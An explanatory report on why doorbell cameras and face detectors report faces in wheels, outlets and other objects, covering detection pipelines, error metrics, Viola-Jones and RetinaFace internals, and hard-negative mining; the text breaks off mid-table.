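# Face pareidolia and false face detections in doorbell cameras and other vision systems

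## What counts as a false face, and how a doorbell camera decides to send an alert

A doorbell camera films the space in front of a door and sends an alert to the owner's phone when something happens there. Many models now run software that detects people and faces, so that a visitor triggers a different alert from a cat or a swaying branch. Sometimes the software reports a person or a face where there is none. One eufy doorbell owner complained in the forum thread *My doorbell send me every day notification with my car wheel* that the device reported the wheel as a human face.

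Face pareidolia is the perception of a face in an object or pattern that has none, usually by someone who knows the face is not real. *Seeing Faces in Things* (Hamilton, Stent and colleagues, 2024) gives coffee stains and clouds as examples. It также introduces Faces in Things, a dataset of about five thousand web images of illusory faces, the face-like arrangements that cause pareidolia. *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* (Chen, Soydaner and Saunders, 2026) notes that people noticing the layout of a face is separate from their deciding what sort of creature has it. Someone can therefore remark that a wheel looks like a face without doubting that it is a wheel, whereas a camera alert usually carries a single label.

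Tests on open models cast some doubt on the idea that the doorbell has a machine form of pareidolia. Chen and colleagues ran RetinaFace, an openly available face detector, on the illusory faces in the Faces in Things dataset. It detected about 1% of them, although people had marked them all as faces. Modern face detectors thus respond to illusory faces far less often than people do, yet owners still receive alerts about wheels. This is partly because several different things in front of the lens can cause a false alert, and partly because the face detector is only one of several programs between the lens and the phone, and some alerts don't depend on it.

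### Four sources of a false face

The wheel may be an accidental face-like pattern, with round shapes, dark holes and a rim that happen to fall roughly where eyes, a mouth and the outline of a head would be. An electrical outlet is the standard example. However, annotators judged only 47% of the faces in Hamilton and colleagues' dataset to be accidental rather than designed. To explain a false report this way, one has to show that the arrangement caused it, usually with a control image, which is a version of the picture without the feature under study. Chen and colleagues cut each region into an 8×8 grid and shuffled the tiles, which keeps the colours and local texture but breaks up the "face". If a model gives the same answer for the shuffled version, the arrangement did not cause that answer.

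A depicted face, such as one on a poster, a television screen, a printed T-shirt or a statue, has eyes, nose and mouth in the right places, but there is no living person behind it. A face detector that reports it has arguably worked correctly, and the error is in concluding that someone is there. Yoni Ben-Meshulam, a software engineer on Google's Nest camera team, told Grippi (2021) in an interview for *Ask a Techspert* that a Nest camera may occasionally mistake a picture on a T-shirt for a real event, because cameras record the world in two dimensions while the task requires an understanding of it in three. He also named statues as a source of confusion. Recognizing facial features more accurately would not prevent any of these errors. Depth information would help with the T-shirt but not with the statue, which is three-dimensional and can be told apart from a person mainly because it never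 moves. To deal with televisions, an indoor Nest camera runs an algorithm that estimates where in the room the screen is.

A reflected face may well belong to a living person. A glass door or a car window can show the face of someone across the street, or of the owner inside the house. The face and the person are both real, but the person is not where the face appears, so a test for whether the face is alive would not catch the error. Chen and colleagues list shadows, reflections and artwork among the ambiguous faces common in practice, though they did not test reflections as a separate group.

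Finally, a model may report a person in a region with no facial structure. Chen and colleagues also tested YOLOv8, an open general-purpose object detector that can report persons. In each of 400 photographs, they compared the region containing the illusory face with a crop from elsewhere in the picture. YOLOv8 reported a person in 26 of the face-like regions (6.5%) and 25 of the background crops (6.25%), so the face-like arrangement did not produce these reports. A few of the reports may have been correct, since Hamilton and colleagues removed images with real human or animal faces but do not mention removing those with a stray hand or sleeve. Errors of this kind must come from texture, context or the model's tendencies, so studying what makes objects look like faces will not explain them.

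The wheel could be an accidental pattern or a region with no facial structure, and we can't tell which from the owner's alert. Even the word "face" in a complaint is weak evidence, because some apps use a face as the icon for any human detection. One eufy owner, in the thread *Motion detection is awful. Where's the AI?*, quotes the maker's claim that the camera "detects body shape and face pattern". A wheel mistaken for a head and shoulders, or for part of a body, would lead to much the same complaint as one mistaken for a face. We would need to know which stage of the camera's processing made the error to tell these cases apart.

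### From the sensor to the phone

The stages below describe a generic camera. Products differ, and some leave out a stage or change the order.

Most detection chains begin with a simple test for change. Many battery-powered doorbells use a passive infrared (PIR) sensor, which measures heat. Ring, Amazon's doorbell brand, says of one model that people are hotter than their surroundings, so the sensor registers a change when someone enters the area. The sensor signals only that something warm has moved. According to eufy, its wired Video Doorbell 2K has no PIR sensor and relies on "pixel changes and AI algorithms". The same support page then describes the trigger as the movement of "an object with temperature", which is hard to reconcile with the lack of a heat sensor. eufy lists car tyres, pillars, chandeliers, shadows, roads and windows as things that may set the doorbell off repeatedly.

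A motionless tyre should not trigger either type of sensor. But a passing car or a moving shadow can, and the software then analyses the whole picture, in which the tyre may be the most person-like object.

Owners can adjust this stage. Ring's *Using Motion Detection* advises lowering the sensitivity, which shortens the detection range, if there are too many false alerts, and raising it if the camera misses events. Ring and eufy also let owners mark out parts of the picture, though eufy warns that too large an ignored zone may cause missed detections. Newer Nest cameras work somewhat differently. Google's *Learn how Nest cameras detect sound and motion* says they analyse the video for people, animals and moving vehicles. A separate feature looks for other changes against a learned background, and Google recommends leaving it off if the owner wants to detect only people, animals and vehicles.

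The next step is person detection. The detector takes in video frames and outputs a bounding box around each object of interest, which is how Ben-Meshulam described the Nest version to Grippi. Each box has a label such as "person" or "vehicle". Ben-Meshulam's team also adds what he called common-sense rules, for instance that heads are attached to people. The detector does not need a visible face, because it has to work when a visitor has turned away or only their arm is in the frame.

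Face detection locates any faces in a frame, or in the part of it inside a person's rectangle, but does not identify them. Many alerts don't depend on this stage. A Nest camera can still send alerts about people when the owner switches off familiar face detection, according to Google's *Learn about familiar face detection*. A false "person" alert about a wheel may therefore not involve a face detector, in which case RetinaFace's 1% would be the wrong figure for comparison.

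Face recognition matches a detected face to a stored identity. The model turns the crop of the face into an embedding, a list of numbers that lets software compare faces by distance. Google calls this a "faceprint". The output is either a name from the owner's library or a label marking the face as unfamiliar. If the face detector mistakes a Batman on a T-shirt for a real face, the image can enter this stage just as a visitor's face does. Google handles such cases afterwards with a "Not a person" button in the app and a category for "your pet, a painting, the TV, and others", although a pet's face is real, just not human. Google also uses signals such as body size and clothing colour to recognise people when their faces are not visible.

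An alert rule then uses the labels and names from the earlier stages, along with the owner's settings, to determine whether the camera sends a notification, saves a recording, does both or does neither. Ring lets owners choose separately for people, vehicles and other motion. With recognition switched on, a general alert that a person is at the door becomes a named one, such as "Mom at Front Door" (Ring, *Introducing Familiar Faces*, 2025), and owners can silence alerts about themselves. The rule cannot check whether a label is correct, so if the person detector has labelled a wheel "person" and the owner has asked for alerts about people, the alert goes out.

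Newer products also use a vision-language model (VLM), which takes an image and text and answers in words, to describe part of the recording in a sentence. According to Ring's *Video Descriptions, Single Event Alert (beta) and Unusual Event Alert (beta)*, its descriptions cover only the first few seconds of an event so that the notification can go out quickly. Ring warns that they may be inaccurate in poor light, in bad weather, with fast movement or at a distance. An optional rule built on these descriptions sends a notification only when an event differs from the recent pattern at that camera. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features*, a "Person seen" notification may later change to a description such as "Person rides bike outside". Apple seems to be moving the same way. CE Pro's *Apple Intelligence Brings Smarter Cameras, Home App Updates to Apple Ecosystem*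 reports new AI features for cameras in the Home app, due in autumn 2026.

Makers disclose more about where the computation happens than about how well it works. Newer Nest cameras run the detection algorithms and all face matching on the device, while Google's subscription service manages the library of face images. For older Nest models, Google describes analysis on its cloud servers. Ring (2025) says its face recognition happens "in the cloud, not on the device", in written answers posted by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. In Apple's *HomeKit camera security*, the camera detects motion and sends the clip to a home hub, an Apple device in the owner's house, which decrypts the video, looks for significant events and identifies faces. The location matters for privacy, and running the analysis on the camera limits the model, because a chip in a doorbell has less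 computing power than a data centre.

### How to count the errors

These stages use two kinds of model. A classifier assigns an image, or a crop from one, to a category such as "person" or "no person". A detector also locates the object in the image. Both attach a confidence score to each candidate, and the system reports only candidates that score above a threshold. A report of a face or person where none is present is a false positive.

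Suppose a camera's trigger passes on 1,000 clips, 100 with a person and 900 without. The numbers in the table are invented, but the pattern they follow is typical.

| Threshold | Persons reported | Persons missed | False positives | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 70 | 30 | 7 | 91% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 45 | 67% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 98 | 2 | 180 | 35% | 98% |

Precision is the share of reports that are correct. At a threshold of 0.5, the camera makes 135 reports and 90 of them are correct, so precision is 67%. Recall is the share of real cases that the camera reports, which is 90 out of 100, or 90%. Lowering the threshold makes the camera report more of the visitors, but also more of the wheels. No threshold eliminates both missed visitors and false reports unless the model scores every person higher than everything else.

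In the table, only 20 of the 58 clips that scored between 0.5 and 0.8 contain a person, about a third, so the score is not a probability. The error rate on empty clips also differs from the share of alerts that are false. At a threshold of 0.5, the model wrongly sends alerts for 45 of the 900 empty clips, or 5%, but those 45 make up 33% of its 135 alerts.

Because precision and recall depend on the threshold, researchers often compare detectors by average precision (AP), which summarises precision over all levels of recall. The calculation starts at the strictest threshold and works down, and it weights the precision at each step by the recall gained there:

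AP = Σ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) × Pₖ

For the three rows above, this gives 0.70 × 0.91 + 0.20 × 0.67 + 0.08 × 0.35, or about 0.80. A real evaluation uses many more thresholds, and for a detector it also requires the reported rectangle to overlap enough with the one a person drew.

Hamilton and colleagues used AP to measure pareidolia. The correct answers in their test were the illusory faces that people had marked, so a high AP means that the detector reports faces where people see them in objects. A low AP is therefore better for anyone who wants few false alerts. Two versions of RetinaFace trained only on human faces reached 7.9% and 2.8%, and after further training on illusory faces they reached 33.9% and 27.1%. Chen and colleagues' 1% is a different measure, the share of illusory faces that the detector accepts.

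This report has no comparable figures for doorbells, whose makers rarely publish their models or error rates. Ben-Meshulam told Grippi that Nest notifications are "very accurate" but not always perfect, without giving a number, and Ring's and eufy's help pages list causes of error but not frequencies. Much of the technical evidence therefore comes from open models such as RetinaFace and YOLOv8, which researchers can run on any image. Such tests can show what kinds of error a detector makes and what changes them, but not how often a particular doorbell makes them. The results also may not carry over to doorbell footage. Ben-Meshulam said that a model built for Google's photo search would not perform well on a Nest camera, because its training images were probably well lit, centred and taken by hand. The photographs in Faces in Things come from the web, and probably few of them look much like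 a driveway at night.

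## How a face detector scores a patch of pixels

A face detector divides a picture into many overlapping patches and computes a confidence score for each. Almost none of them contain a face. With 100,000 patches, a detector that wrongly accepts only one in 10,000 would report about ten false faces in every picture, so a usable detector needs an even lower error rate.

Older detectors add up the results of simple tests of light and dark whose general form the designers chose. Newer ones are convolutional neural networks, which learn their own tests from examples. A North American electrical outlet, with two upright slots above a round hole, can serve as a test object for both.

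### Light and dark rectangles

Viola and Jones described a fast detector in *Robust Real-time Object Detection* (2001). They gave the full account in *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (2004), reporting 15 frames per second on a 700 MHz desktop processor. The detector examines one greyscale window of 24×24 pixels at a time. It slides the window across the picture, then enlarges the window by a quarter and scans again to find larger faces.

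The detector measures rectangle features within each window. The simplest is the difference in total brightness between two adjacent rectangles of the same size. Others compare a central rectangle with the two beside it, or one diagonal pair of rectangles with the other pair. A 24×24 window contains about 160,000 such features, although it has only 576 pixels.

Adding up the pixels afresh for every rectangle would be slow. Viola and Jones therefore compute an integral image once per picture, in which each point holds the sum of all the pixels above it and to its left, including its own:

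ii(x, y) = Σ i(x′, y′), over all x′ ≤ x and y′ ≤ y

The program can then find the sum inside any rectangle with four look-ups. It adds the values at the bottom right and top left corners and subtracts those at the top right and bottom left. This takes the same time for a rectangle of any size, so enlarging the window does not slow the detector down.

A learning procedure called AdaBoost picks out the useful features. In each round it finds the single feature and cut-off that best separate the faces from the non-faces in the training set. It then gives more weight to the examples that this test got wrong, so that the next round concentrates on them. No single test is good. The features chosen early have error rates between 0.1 and 0.3, and the later ones between 0.4 and 0.5, which is little better than guessing. The classifier combines them in a weighted vote, where hₜ is 1 if the window passes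 test t and 0 if it fails, and εₜ is the weighted error of that test in training:

accept if Σ αₜhₜ ≥ ½ Σ αₜ, with αₜ = log((1 − εₜ) / εₜ)

The first feature AdaBoost chose compares the eye region with the upper cheeks, which are usually lighter. The second compares the eyes with the bridge of the nose.

An outlet can pass both tests. Suppose the plate has a brightness of 200 on a scale from 0 to 255, and each slot is 2 pixels wide and 6 high with a brightness of 40. A rectangle 16 pixels wide and 6 high that covers both slots contains 24 dark pixels and 72 light ones, and their brightness values add up to 15,360. A rectangle of the same size just below it covers only bare plate and adds up to 19,200. The difference is 3,840, whereas on a blank wall it would be zero. If the cut-off is 2,000, the outlet passes as a pair of eyes above paler cheeks. The strip of plate between the slots is also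 lighter than the slots, as the bridge of a nose is lighter than the eyes on either side.

Suppose the outlet fails a third test, for hair above a forehead. If the three tests have errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, their weights are 2.20, 1.39 and 0.85. The outlet scores 3.59 out of a possible 4.44, and it needs only 2.22 to pass. The brightness values, cut-off and third test are invented, but the real detector adds up the weights in the same way, without checking whether the dark regions are eyes.

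### The cascade

A vote with so few features accepts far too many windows that contain no face. Viola and Jones also built a classifier with 200 features, which found 95% of faces and wrongly accepted one window in 14,084. They wanted an error rate closer to one in a million, but adding more features to every vote would have made the detector too slow.

They arranged a series of classifiers in a cascade instead. A window that fails any stage is out, and only a window that passes every stage counts as a face. If stage i passes a share dᵢ of the faces that reach it and a share fᵢ of the non-faces, the rates for a cascade of K stages are

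D = d₁ × d₂ × … × dₖ

F = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ

where D is the overall detection rate and F the overall false positive rate. With ten stages that each pass 99% of faces and 30% of non-faces, D is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, and F is 0.30¹⁰, or about 0.000006. Each stage may be quite bad at rejecting non-faces as long as it almost never loses a face. Viola and Jones get this balance by lowering the passing mark of a stage below the half used in the formula above. Their opening stage has only the two eye features. It passes close to 100% of faces and about half of everything else.

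Each rate in the multiplication applies only to the windows that passed the earlier stages, which are the more face-like ones, so an outlet does not face ten independent tests. Viola and Jones trained each stage on non-faces that the earlier stages had wrongly accepted, a form of hard negative, and found that the task became harder at later stages. The first seven stages have 2, 10, 25, 25, 50, 50 and 50 features. The finished detector has 38 stages and 6,060 features, but it computes only about eight features for an average window, because it rejects most windows right away.

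The 0.000006 is also a share of all windows, not the chance that a particular outlet passes. The detector always returns the same result for the same pixels, so an outlet that passes every stage in one frame will probably pass in the next.

Viola and Jones tested the detector on the MIT+CMU set, which has 130 images and 507 labelled frontal faces. In the finer of two scans, it examined 75,081,800 windows, or about 578,000 per image. The ten-stage cascade in the example would wrongly accept about 3.4 windows in an image with that many. Viola and Jones considered it important for many practical tasks to average fewer than one false positive per image. The table gives some of their results, with the averages per image added.

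| False detections in 130 images | Average per image | Share of the 507 faces found |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.08 | 76.1% |
| 50 | 0.38 | 91.4% |
| 95 | 0.73 | 92.9% |
| 167 | 1.28 | 93.9% |
| 422 | 3.25 | 94.1% |

Fifty false detections would be one for every 1.5 million windows in the finer scan, although the program merges overlapping detections before counting them. When the detector is allowed 422 false detections instead of 50, it finds only about 14 more faces. The test also seems to count some depicted faces as correct detections, because five of the images contain line-drawn faces, and a competing group removed those images before reporting its own result.

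The detector's failures fit the features it uses. Viola and Jones noticed that it sometimes fails when a face is very dark against a bright background. It also usually misses a face with covered eyes but usually finds one with a covered mouth, which suggests that the outlet's slots matter more than its round hole.

Programmers used this detector for many years through OpenCV, a widely used open-source library for computer vision. In its slides on version 5, OpenCV (2025) describes moving the detector out of the main part of the library and advises users to choose deep learning for object detection.

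### How RetinaFace computes its score

RetinaFace, the open detector that Chen and colleagues tested, is a convolutional network. It slides small grids of weights, called filters, over the picture. At each position, it multiplies the values under the grid by the weights and adds up the results. A rectangle feature is a simple filter of this kind, with weights of plus and minus one. In a convolutional network, training sets the weights, and each layer applies its filters to the output of the previous layer. Early layers tend to respond to edges and spots, and later layers to combinations of them.

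The output of a layer is a feature map, a grid with a list of numbers at each point that describes the picture around it. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *RetinaFace*, use five maps, from a fine grid for small faces to a coarse one for large faces. The network also passes information from the coarse maps to the finer ones. At every point on every map it considers three square anchor boxes, which are candidate positions and sizes for a face. For a picture of 640×640 pixels, this gives the following anchors:

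| Feature map | Spacing in pixels | Anchor sizes in pixels | Number of anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160×160 | 4 | 16, 20, 25 | 76,800 |
| 80×80 | 8 | 32, 40, 51 | 19,200 |
| 40×40 | 16 | 64, 81, 102 | 4,800 |
| 20×20 | 32 | 128, 161, 203 | 1,200 |
| 10×10 | 64 | 256, 323, 406 | 300 |

There are 102,300 anchors in total, and three quarters of them are on the finest map. Deng and colleagues accept a risk of more false positives from these small anchors in order to find tiny faces.

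For each anchor, the network turns the 256 numbers at that point into a face score. It computes one weighted sum for "face" and another for "not face", and a function called softmax converts the difference between them, z, into a number from 0 to 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If the evidence is balanced, z is 0 and the score is 0.5. The network also predicts how to shift and resize the anchor to fit the face, and where the eye centres, nose tip and mouth corners are. For training, Deng and colleagues added an output that predicts the three-dimensional shape of the face.

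The network predicts five landmarks for every anchor, whether or not it contains a face. Training corrects them only on real faces, because the training formula multiplies the box and landmark errors by zero when the anchor contains background. The network therefore never learns to omit landmarks from other objects, such as an electrical outlet, and five neatly placed points on an object are no evidence that it resembles a face. Learning to place landmarks does improve the features that the score also uses. Adding landmarks raised average precision on the hardest part of WIDER FACE, a large collection of photographs with labelled faces, from 91.3% to 91.7%.

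The score also depends on the pixels around the box. RetinaFace has context modules that widen the area each point draws on, because a tiny face has little detail. Deng and colleagues graded about 199,000 faces from WIDER FACE and put about 94,000 in a class for faces that one can "distinguish by context". A detector trained on such examples has to accept some blurs because of what surrounds them, so a round blur above what looks like a pair of shoulders may well score higher than the same blur on a bare wall.

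Suppose the outlet is about 30 pixels across, so the best fit is a 32-pixel anchor on the 80×80 map. The two dark slots and the hole below them add 3 to z. The plastic's hard, flat texture subtracts 2, and the lack of a head or shoulders subtracts another 2. That makes z −1 and the score 0.27, and the detector reports nothing. In a dim, blurred frame, the texture and surroundings are harder to make out, so they might subtract only 0.5 and 1. The slots and hole still add 3, but z is now 1.5 and the score 0.82 because the evidence against a face is weaker. The detector would report a face with a threshold of 0.5 but not with one of 0.85. These numbers are also invented, and the features in a real network rarely match such tidy descriptions.

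Several anchors usually fit the same object, so the last step is to remove duplicates. The common method, non-maximum suppression, keeps the box with the highest score, deletes any other box that overlaps it too much, and repeats this with the boxes that remain. Overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of 30×30 pixels, one shifted sideways by 10, share 600 pixels and cover 1,200 in total, so their overlap is 0.5. With a limit of 0.4, the method deletes the lower-scoring box. Deng and colleagues used a related method, box voting, with the same limit. Both methods can reduce five false detections of the same outlet to one, but neither can remove the one that remains.

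### What runs on small devices

The most accurate version of RetinaFace in the 2019 paper takes up 262 MB and needs a powerful graphics processor to process 13 pictures of 640×480 pixels per second. Deng and colleagues also built a version of about 1 MB that processes 16 such pictures per second on a small ARM chip. On the hard part of WIDER FACE, the small version's average precision is 78.2%, compared with 91.8% for the large version. The small version doesn't use the finest map, so it has fewer small anchors.

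Small detectors have improved since then without changing much in outline. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Weave Mamba Fusion*, present WeaveFace, which combines information from neighbouring feature maps in a new way. It keeps anchors of the RetinaFace type, predicts a score, a box and landmarks for each, and applies non-maximum suppression. It has 16,800 anchors for a 640×640 picture, two at each point of three maps. Kim and Jung compare it with other detectors, some of whose figures come from earlier publications:

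| Detector | Parameters (millions) | AP on the hard part of WIDER FACE |
|---|---|---|
| RetinaFace, large backbone | 29.50 | 91.4% |
| SCRFD-0.5GF | 0.57 | 86.2% |
| RetinaFace Lite | 0.44 | 82.5% |
| WeaveFace | 0.34 | 87.1% |
| FDLite | 0.24 | 82.3% |
| EResFD | 0.09 | 80.4% |

WeaveFace comes within about four points of the large RetinaFace with roughly one ninetieth of the parameters (the numbers set during training). These results come from running each picture at several sizes and merging the detections, which a doorbell may not have time to do. The test photographs also have an average of about twelve labelled faces each, whereas a doorbell mostly films scenes with no face.

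Wang and Feng's OpenCV tutorial, *DNN-based Face Detection And Recognition*, uses a May 2026 version of a detector called YuNet. It lists the detection model at 338 KB, about a hundredth of the size of the face recognition model that goes with it. The example program discards any face that scores below 0.85. An earlier version of YuNet has only about 75,000 parameters, according to Hugging Face's *YuNet Face Detection (GGUF)*. This earlier version outputs a confidence value, an estimate of overlap, a box and five landmarks, on maps with spacings of 8, 16 and 32 pixels.

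Other developers adapt general object detectors. The survey *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) lists the YOLO and SSD families for real-time face detection and a small version, MobileNet-SSD, for devices with limited resources. *The Impact of Image Resolution on Face Detection* (2025) compares the smallest versions of YOLOv11 and YOLOv12 with MTCNN, an older cascade of neural networks, and finds both YOLO models much faster.

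None of this establishes which model a particular doorbell contains, but Frigate, an open-source program that records video from home cameras, is easier to inspect. Frigate's *Face Recognition* page explains that, with the default models, the program must detect a person before it runs a lightweight face detector on the CPU. The two models then work like the stages of a cascade, so the person detector must classify an electrical outlet as a person before the face detector can report a face in it. With a model that detects faces natively, face detection can run at the same time as object detection.

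### Why a non-face can score high

All these detectors reduce a patch of pixels to a shorter description and compute the score from that. Two patches with the same description get the same score, however different they look to a person. The space of possible descriptions is called feature space. A false positive is often a patch that looks very different from any face but has a description close to those of faces in feature space.

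Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2012), in *Inverting and Visualizing Features for Object Detection*, found a way to look at this directly. Their method became known as HOGgles, after the features it makes visible. HOG stands for histogram of oriented gradients, a description that records the directions and strengths of edges in each small part of a picture and discards most other information. Because many pictures share the same HOG description, no formula can recover the original. Vondrick and colleagues instead looked for a natural-looking picture x whose description φ(x) comes close to the given description y:

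minimise ‖φ(x) − y‖²

Their best method for human viewers learned roughly a thousand pairs from a large image collection, each made up of a small piece of picture and its HOG description. To turn a HOG description into a picture, the program rebuilds the description from the HOG elements, then adds up the matching pieces of picture in the same proportions.

Vondrick and colleagues drew pictures from the HOG features of the highest-scoring false alarms from a leading object detector of the time. The detector had reported a car in water, people in cherries and chairs in buses. These errors made little sense in the original photographs, but in the pictures drawn from the features, the false cars looked like cars and the false people looked like people. Vondrick and colleagues concluded that the features caused these errors, and that a better learning algorithm or more data would probably not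 remove them.

The drawing method may add some of the resemblance, since it builds every picture from pieces of real photographs, but a further experiment by Vondrick and colleagues makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. They asked online workers to do the detector's job using only the pictures drawn from its features, with about 5,000 windows per category and 25 people judging each. The workers did about as well as the detector on cars and slightly better on chairs. When they judged chairs from the original photographs, they were almost perfect, so the information that would have corrected the errors was in the photographs but mostly missing from the features. The workers did slightly worse than the detector only at finding people, which the researchers attributed to a human tendency to see people in abstract drawings, a tendency close to pareidolia.

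The conclusion about more data does not apply to RetinaFace, because its convolutional network learns its features, whereas HOG features are fixed. Training on outlets could in principle teach the network to keep the details that distinguish them from faces. But it still discards a lot of information, since a 256-pixel anchor covers 65,536 pixels and the network computes its score from 256 numbers. The score depends only on a weighted sum of those numbers, so a patch can score highly without matching a face in every respect, as long as it has enough features that count towards "face" and not too many that count against. Softmax also divides its total between only two outputs, with no third for a patch unlike anything in training, so a strange object can get a confident score.

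In *Understanding Fake Faces* (2018), Natsume, Inoue and colleagues looked for this overlap in detectors of both generations. They ran the Viola-Jones detector and a convolutional network on large image collections and used a separate program to remove detections that contained people. This left 26,006 false faces from Viola-Jones and 77,885 from the network, most of which did not look like faces to a person. They then trained a new classifier to separate these false faces from other objects, without showing it any real faces. When tested on real faces, the classifier grouped 99.7% of them with the false faces if it had been trained on the Viola-Jones errors, and 99.9% if trained on the network's. They took this to mean that the false faces resemble real ones in feature space.

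The non-faces, false faces and real faces in this test each came from a different image collection, so a classifier could have done well just by learning to recognise the style of the non-face collection. The removal program may also have left in some depicted faces, such as statues and posters. In a separate experiment that avoids the first problem, Natsume and colleagues trained a network to generate new images in the style of the false faces alone. These images had something like eyes, a mouth and the outline of a face.

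They also tested 1,313 illusory faces that people had collected online. Viola-Jones detected a face in 1.06% of them and in 0.84% of the same number of pictures without faces, a difference of about three images. The convolutional detector did so in 7.09% of the illusory faces and 1.83% of the pictures without faces. Both detectors found about 87% of real faces. The arrangement that makes people see a face therefore made almost no difference to the older detector, Viola-Jones, and some difference to the newer one, though the two sets of pictures also differed in other ways.

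Natsume and colleagues generated images from the illusory faces and from the detectors' errors. The images from the illusory faces had clearer eyes and mouths but lacked the outline of a face. They suggested that people rely mainly on the eyes and mouth, while detectors also use the contour. If so, a detector may be more likely to mistake a car wheel for a face, because of its round edge, than an outlet that looks more like a face to us, though they did not test this.

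## How training data decide which objects pass for faces

A face detector gets its weights from training, so the pictures its developers choose determine whether a round edge or a pair of dark spots counts towards "face". For each labelled patch, the training program compares the detector's score with the label and adjusts the weights to bring the score closer to the label. This gradually forms a boundary in feature space between faces and non-faces. The examples fix the boundary only in the parts of feature space where they lie, so whether an object unlike any of them falls on the face side is largely accidental.

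Suppose a detector scores each image patch from 0 to 1 on two features, a pair of dark spots and skin-like texture. The faces in training score 0.9 on both. The non-faces are all bare walls and score 0.1 on both. Every rule in the table sorts these examples correctly, but they give different results for three things that were not in training.

| Rule for accepting a patch | Outlet (spots 0.8, skin 0.1) | Hand (spots 0.2, skin 0.9) | Visitor whose cap hides the eyes (spots 0.3, skin 0.9) |
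|---|---|---|---|
| Spots above 0.5 | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Skin above 0.5 | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| Spots plus skin above 1.5 | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

The examples don't favour any one rule, so which one the model learns depends on details such as the starting weights. If the developers add outlets and hands to the non-faces, only the third rule still fits. It classifies both objects correctly but misses the face of the visitor in the cap.

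In *From COCO to COCO-FP*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested general object detectors that had learned 80 categories from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. The categories include bears but not koalas, sea lions or dugongs, and a leading detector often reported all three as bears.

A face detector learns what is not a face mostly from the backgrounds of its training photographs. WIDER FACE, the collection used to train RetinaFace, has 32,203 photographs from 61 kinds of event, and any patch without a labelled face can serve as a non-face example. Nada, Sindagi and colleagues (2018), in *Pushing the Limits of Unconstrained Face Detection*, point out that almost every image in the existing face datasets contains at least one labelled face. A driveway at night with a parked car and no people is probably rare in such collections.

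Missing labels also change what a detector accepts as a face. *CMS-RCNN* (2016) examined its detector's 20 highest-scoring false positives on WIDER FACE. Most were real faces that the annotators had missed, and the others had both a face-like pattern and the shape of a human body. If the training photographs have similar gaps, they teach the detector to reject some real faces.

### Hard-negative mining

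Most non-faces teach a detector very little, because it already rejects them. RetinaFace's training reduces a quantity called the loss, which for each anchor depends on the face score p:

loss = −log(p) for a face, −log(1 − p) for a non-face

An anchor pushes on z, the balance of evidence behind its score p, with a strength of p − y, where y is 1 for a face and 0 for a non-face. A patch of wall with a score of 0.001 pushes with a strength of 0.001, and an outlet with a score of 0.82 pushes 820 times as hard. But 100,000 such patches of wall in one picture push with a combined strength of 100, far more than the outlet's 0.82.

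Hard-negative mining deliberately selects non-faces that the detector tends to get wrong. RetinaFace does this during training through online hard example mining, which concentrates on the examples with the highest loss. According to *A Comparative Study of Face Detection Algorithms for Masked Face Detection* (2023), it uses at most three negative (non-face) anchors for every positive one. If a picture has twelve faces and each matches five anchors, training would use at most 180 of the roughly 102,000 negative anchors.

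This method can select only from the photographs already in the training set. To find other mistakes, developers can run the trained detector on new pictures, add its false positives to the training set as non-faces, train again and repeat. Viola and Jones built a version of this into their cascade. *Unsupervised Hard Example Mining from Videos for Improved Object Detection* (Jin, RoyChowdhury and colleagues, 2018) cites a 1994 method by Sung and Poggio as an early example. It also explains that finding false positives by hand had become laborious because modern detectors typically made only about one per 1,000 images.

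Jin and colleagues found a way to do it automatically with video. They reasoned that an object such as a hand resembles a face only from certain angles, so a false detection often flickers on for one frame and disappears in the next. Their procedure for faces has four steps:

1. Run a trained detector on every frame and keep the detections that score above 0.8.
2. For each detection, search up to five frames before and after it for the same patch of picture, within 100 pixels of the original box.
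3. Compare the patch's position in the adjacent frames with the detector's reports there. If they overlap by less than 0.2, treat the detection as isolated and label it a non-face.
4. Label the steady detections as faces, keep the frames that contain at least one of each kind, and train the detector further on these frames and the original photographs.

They applied this to 101 sitcom videos, a feature film and 89 YouTube videos of events such as debates and choir practices, and obtained 13,888 frames. When they checked 511 of the isolated detections, 453 were not faces, 16 were faces and 42 were unclear. Many of the false faces were hands, ears and chests, partly because the videos were full of people. A camera facing a driveway would presumably produce different false faces.

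The new examples made little difference to average precision on WIDER FACE:

| Further training | Easy part | Medium part | Hard part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs only | 91.0% | 85.2% | 49.3% |
| Plus isolated detections as non-faces | 90.9% | 85.3% | 49.4% |
| Plus faces the detector missed for a single frame | 92.1% | 86.4% | 49.2% |
| Plus isolated detections wrongly labelled as faces | 82.9% | 79.0% | 43.4% |

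The last row shows a control in which Jin and colleagues used the same video frames but labelled every high-scoring detection as a face. These wrong labels worsened the detector's performance far more than the correct labels improved it.

The method worked better for detecting pedestrians, a task closer to what triggers a doorbell alert. The share of pedestrians missed, averaged over a range of false positive rates, fell from 22.4% with extra training alone to 18.8% when the training used the isolated detections as examples of non-pedestrians. But on a stronger pedestrian detector, the same kind of examples helped only at settings that allow few false positives, and the detector found fewer of the real pedestrians.

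Jin and colleagues claim only that isolated detections tend to be false, which leaves open whether most false detections are isolated. With a doorbell they may well not be, because the camera is fixed and a wheel parked in front of it looks nearly the same from one frame to the next. If the detector consistently mistakes the wheel for a face, the fourth step would label it a face and train the detector to repeat the mistake. Detections that stay in exactly the same place for days might be a better source of hard negatives for such a camera.

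### Tests with pictures that contain no face

The benefits of hard-negative mining should show up on pictures without faces, but most face benchmarks contain hardly any. Nada and colleagues deliberately included them in the Unconstrained Face Detection Dataset. Of its 6,424 images, 3,450 are distractors with no human face, though they may contain animal faces, hands or other things a detector could mistake for one. The rest show people in rain, snow or haze, in very bright or dark scenes, in blurred pictures, or through a dirty or wet lens.

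Nada and colleagues took four detectors trained on WIDER FACE and measured their average precision with and without the distractors.

| Detector | AP without distractors | AP with distractors | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 56.4% | 52.1% | 4.3 |
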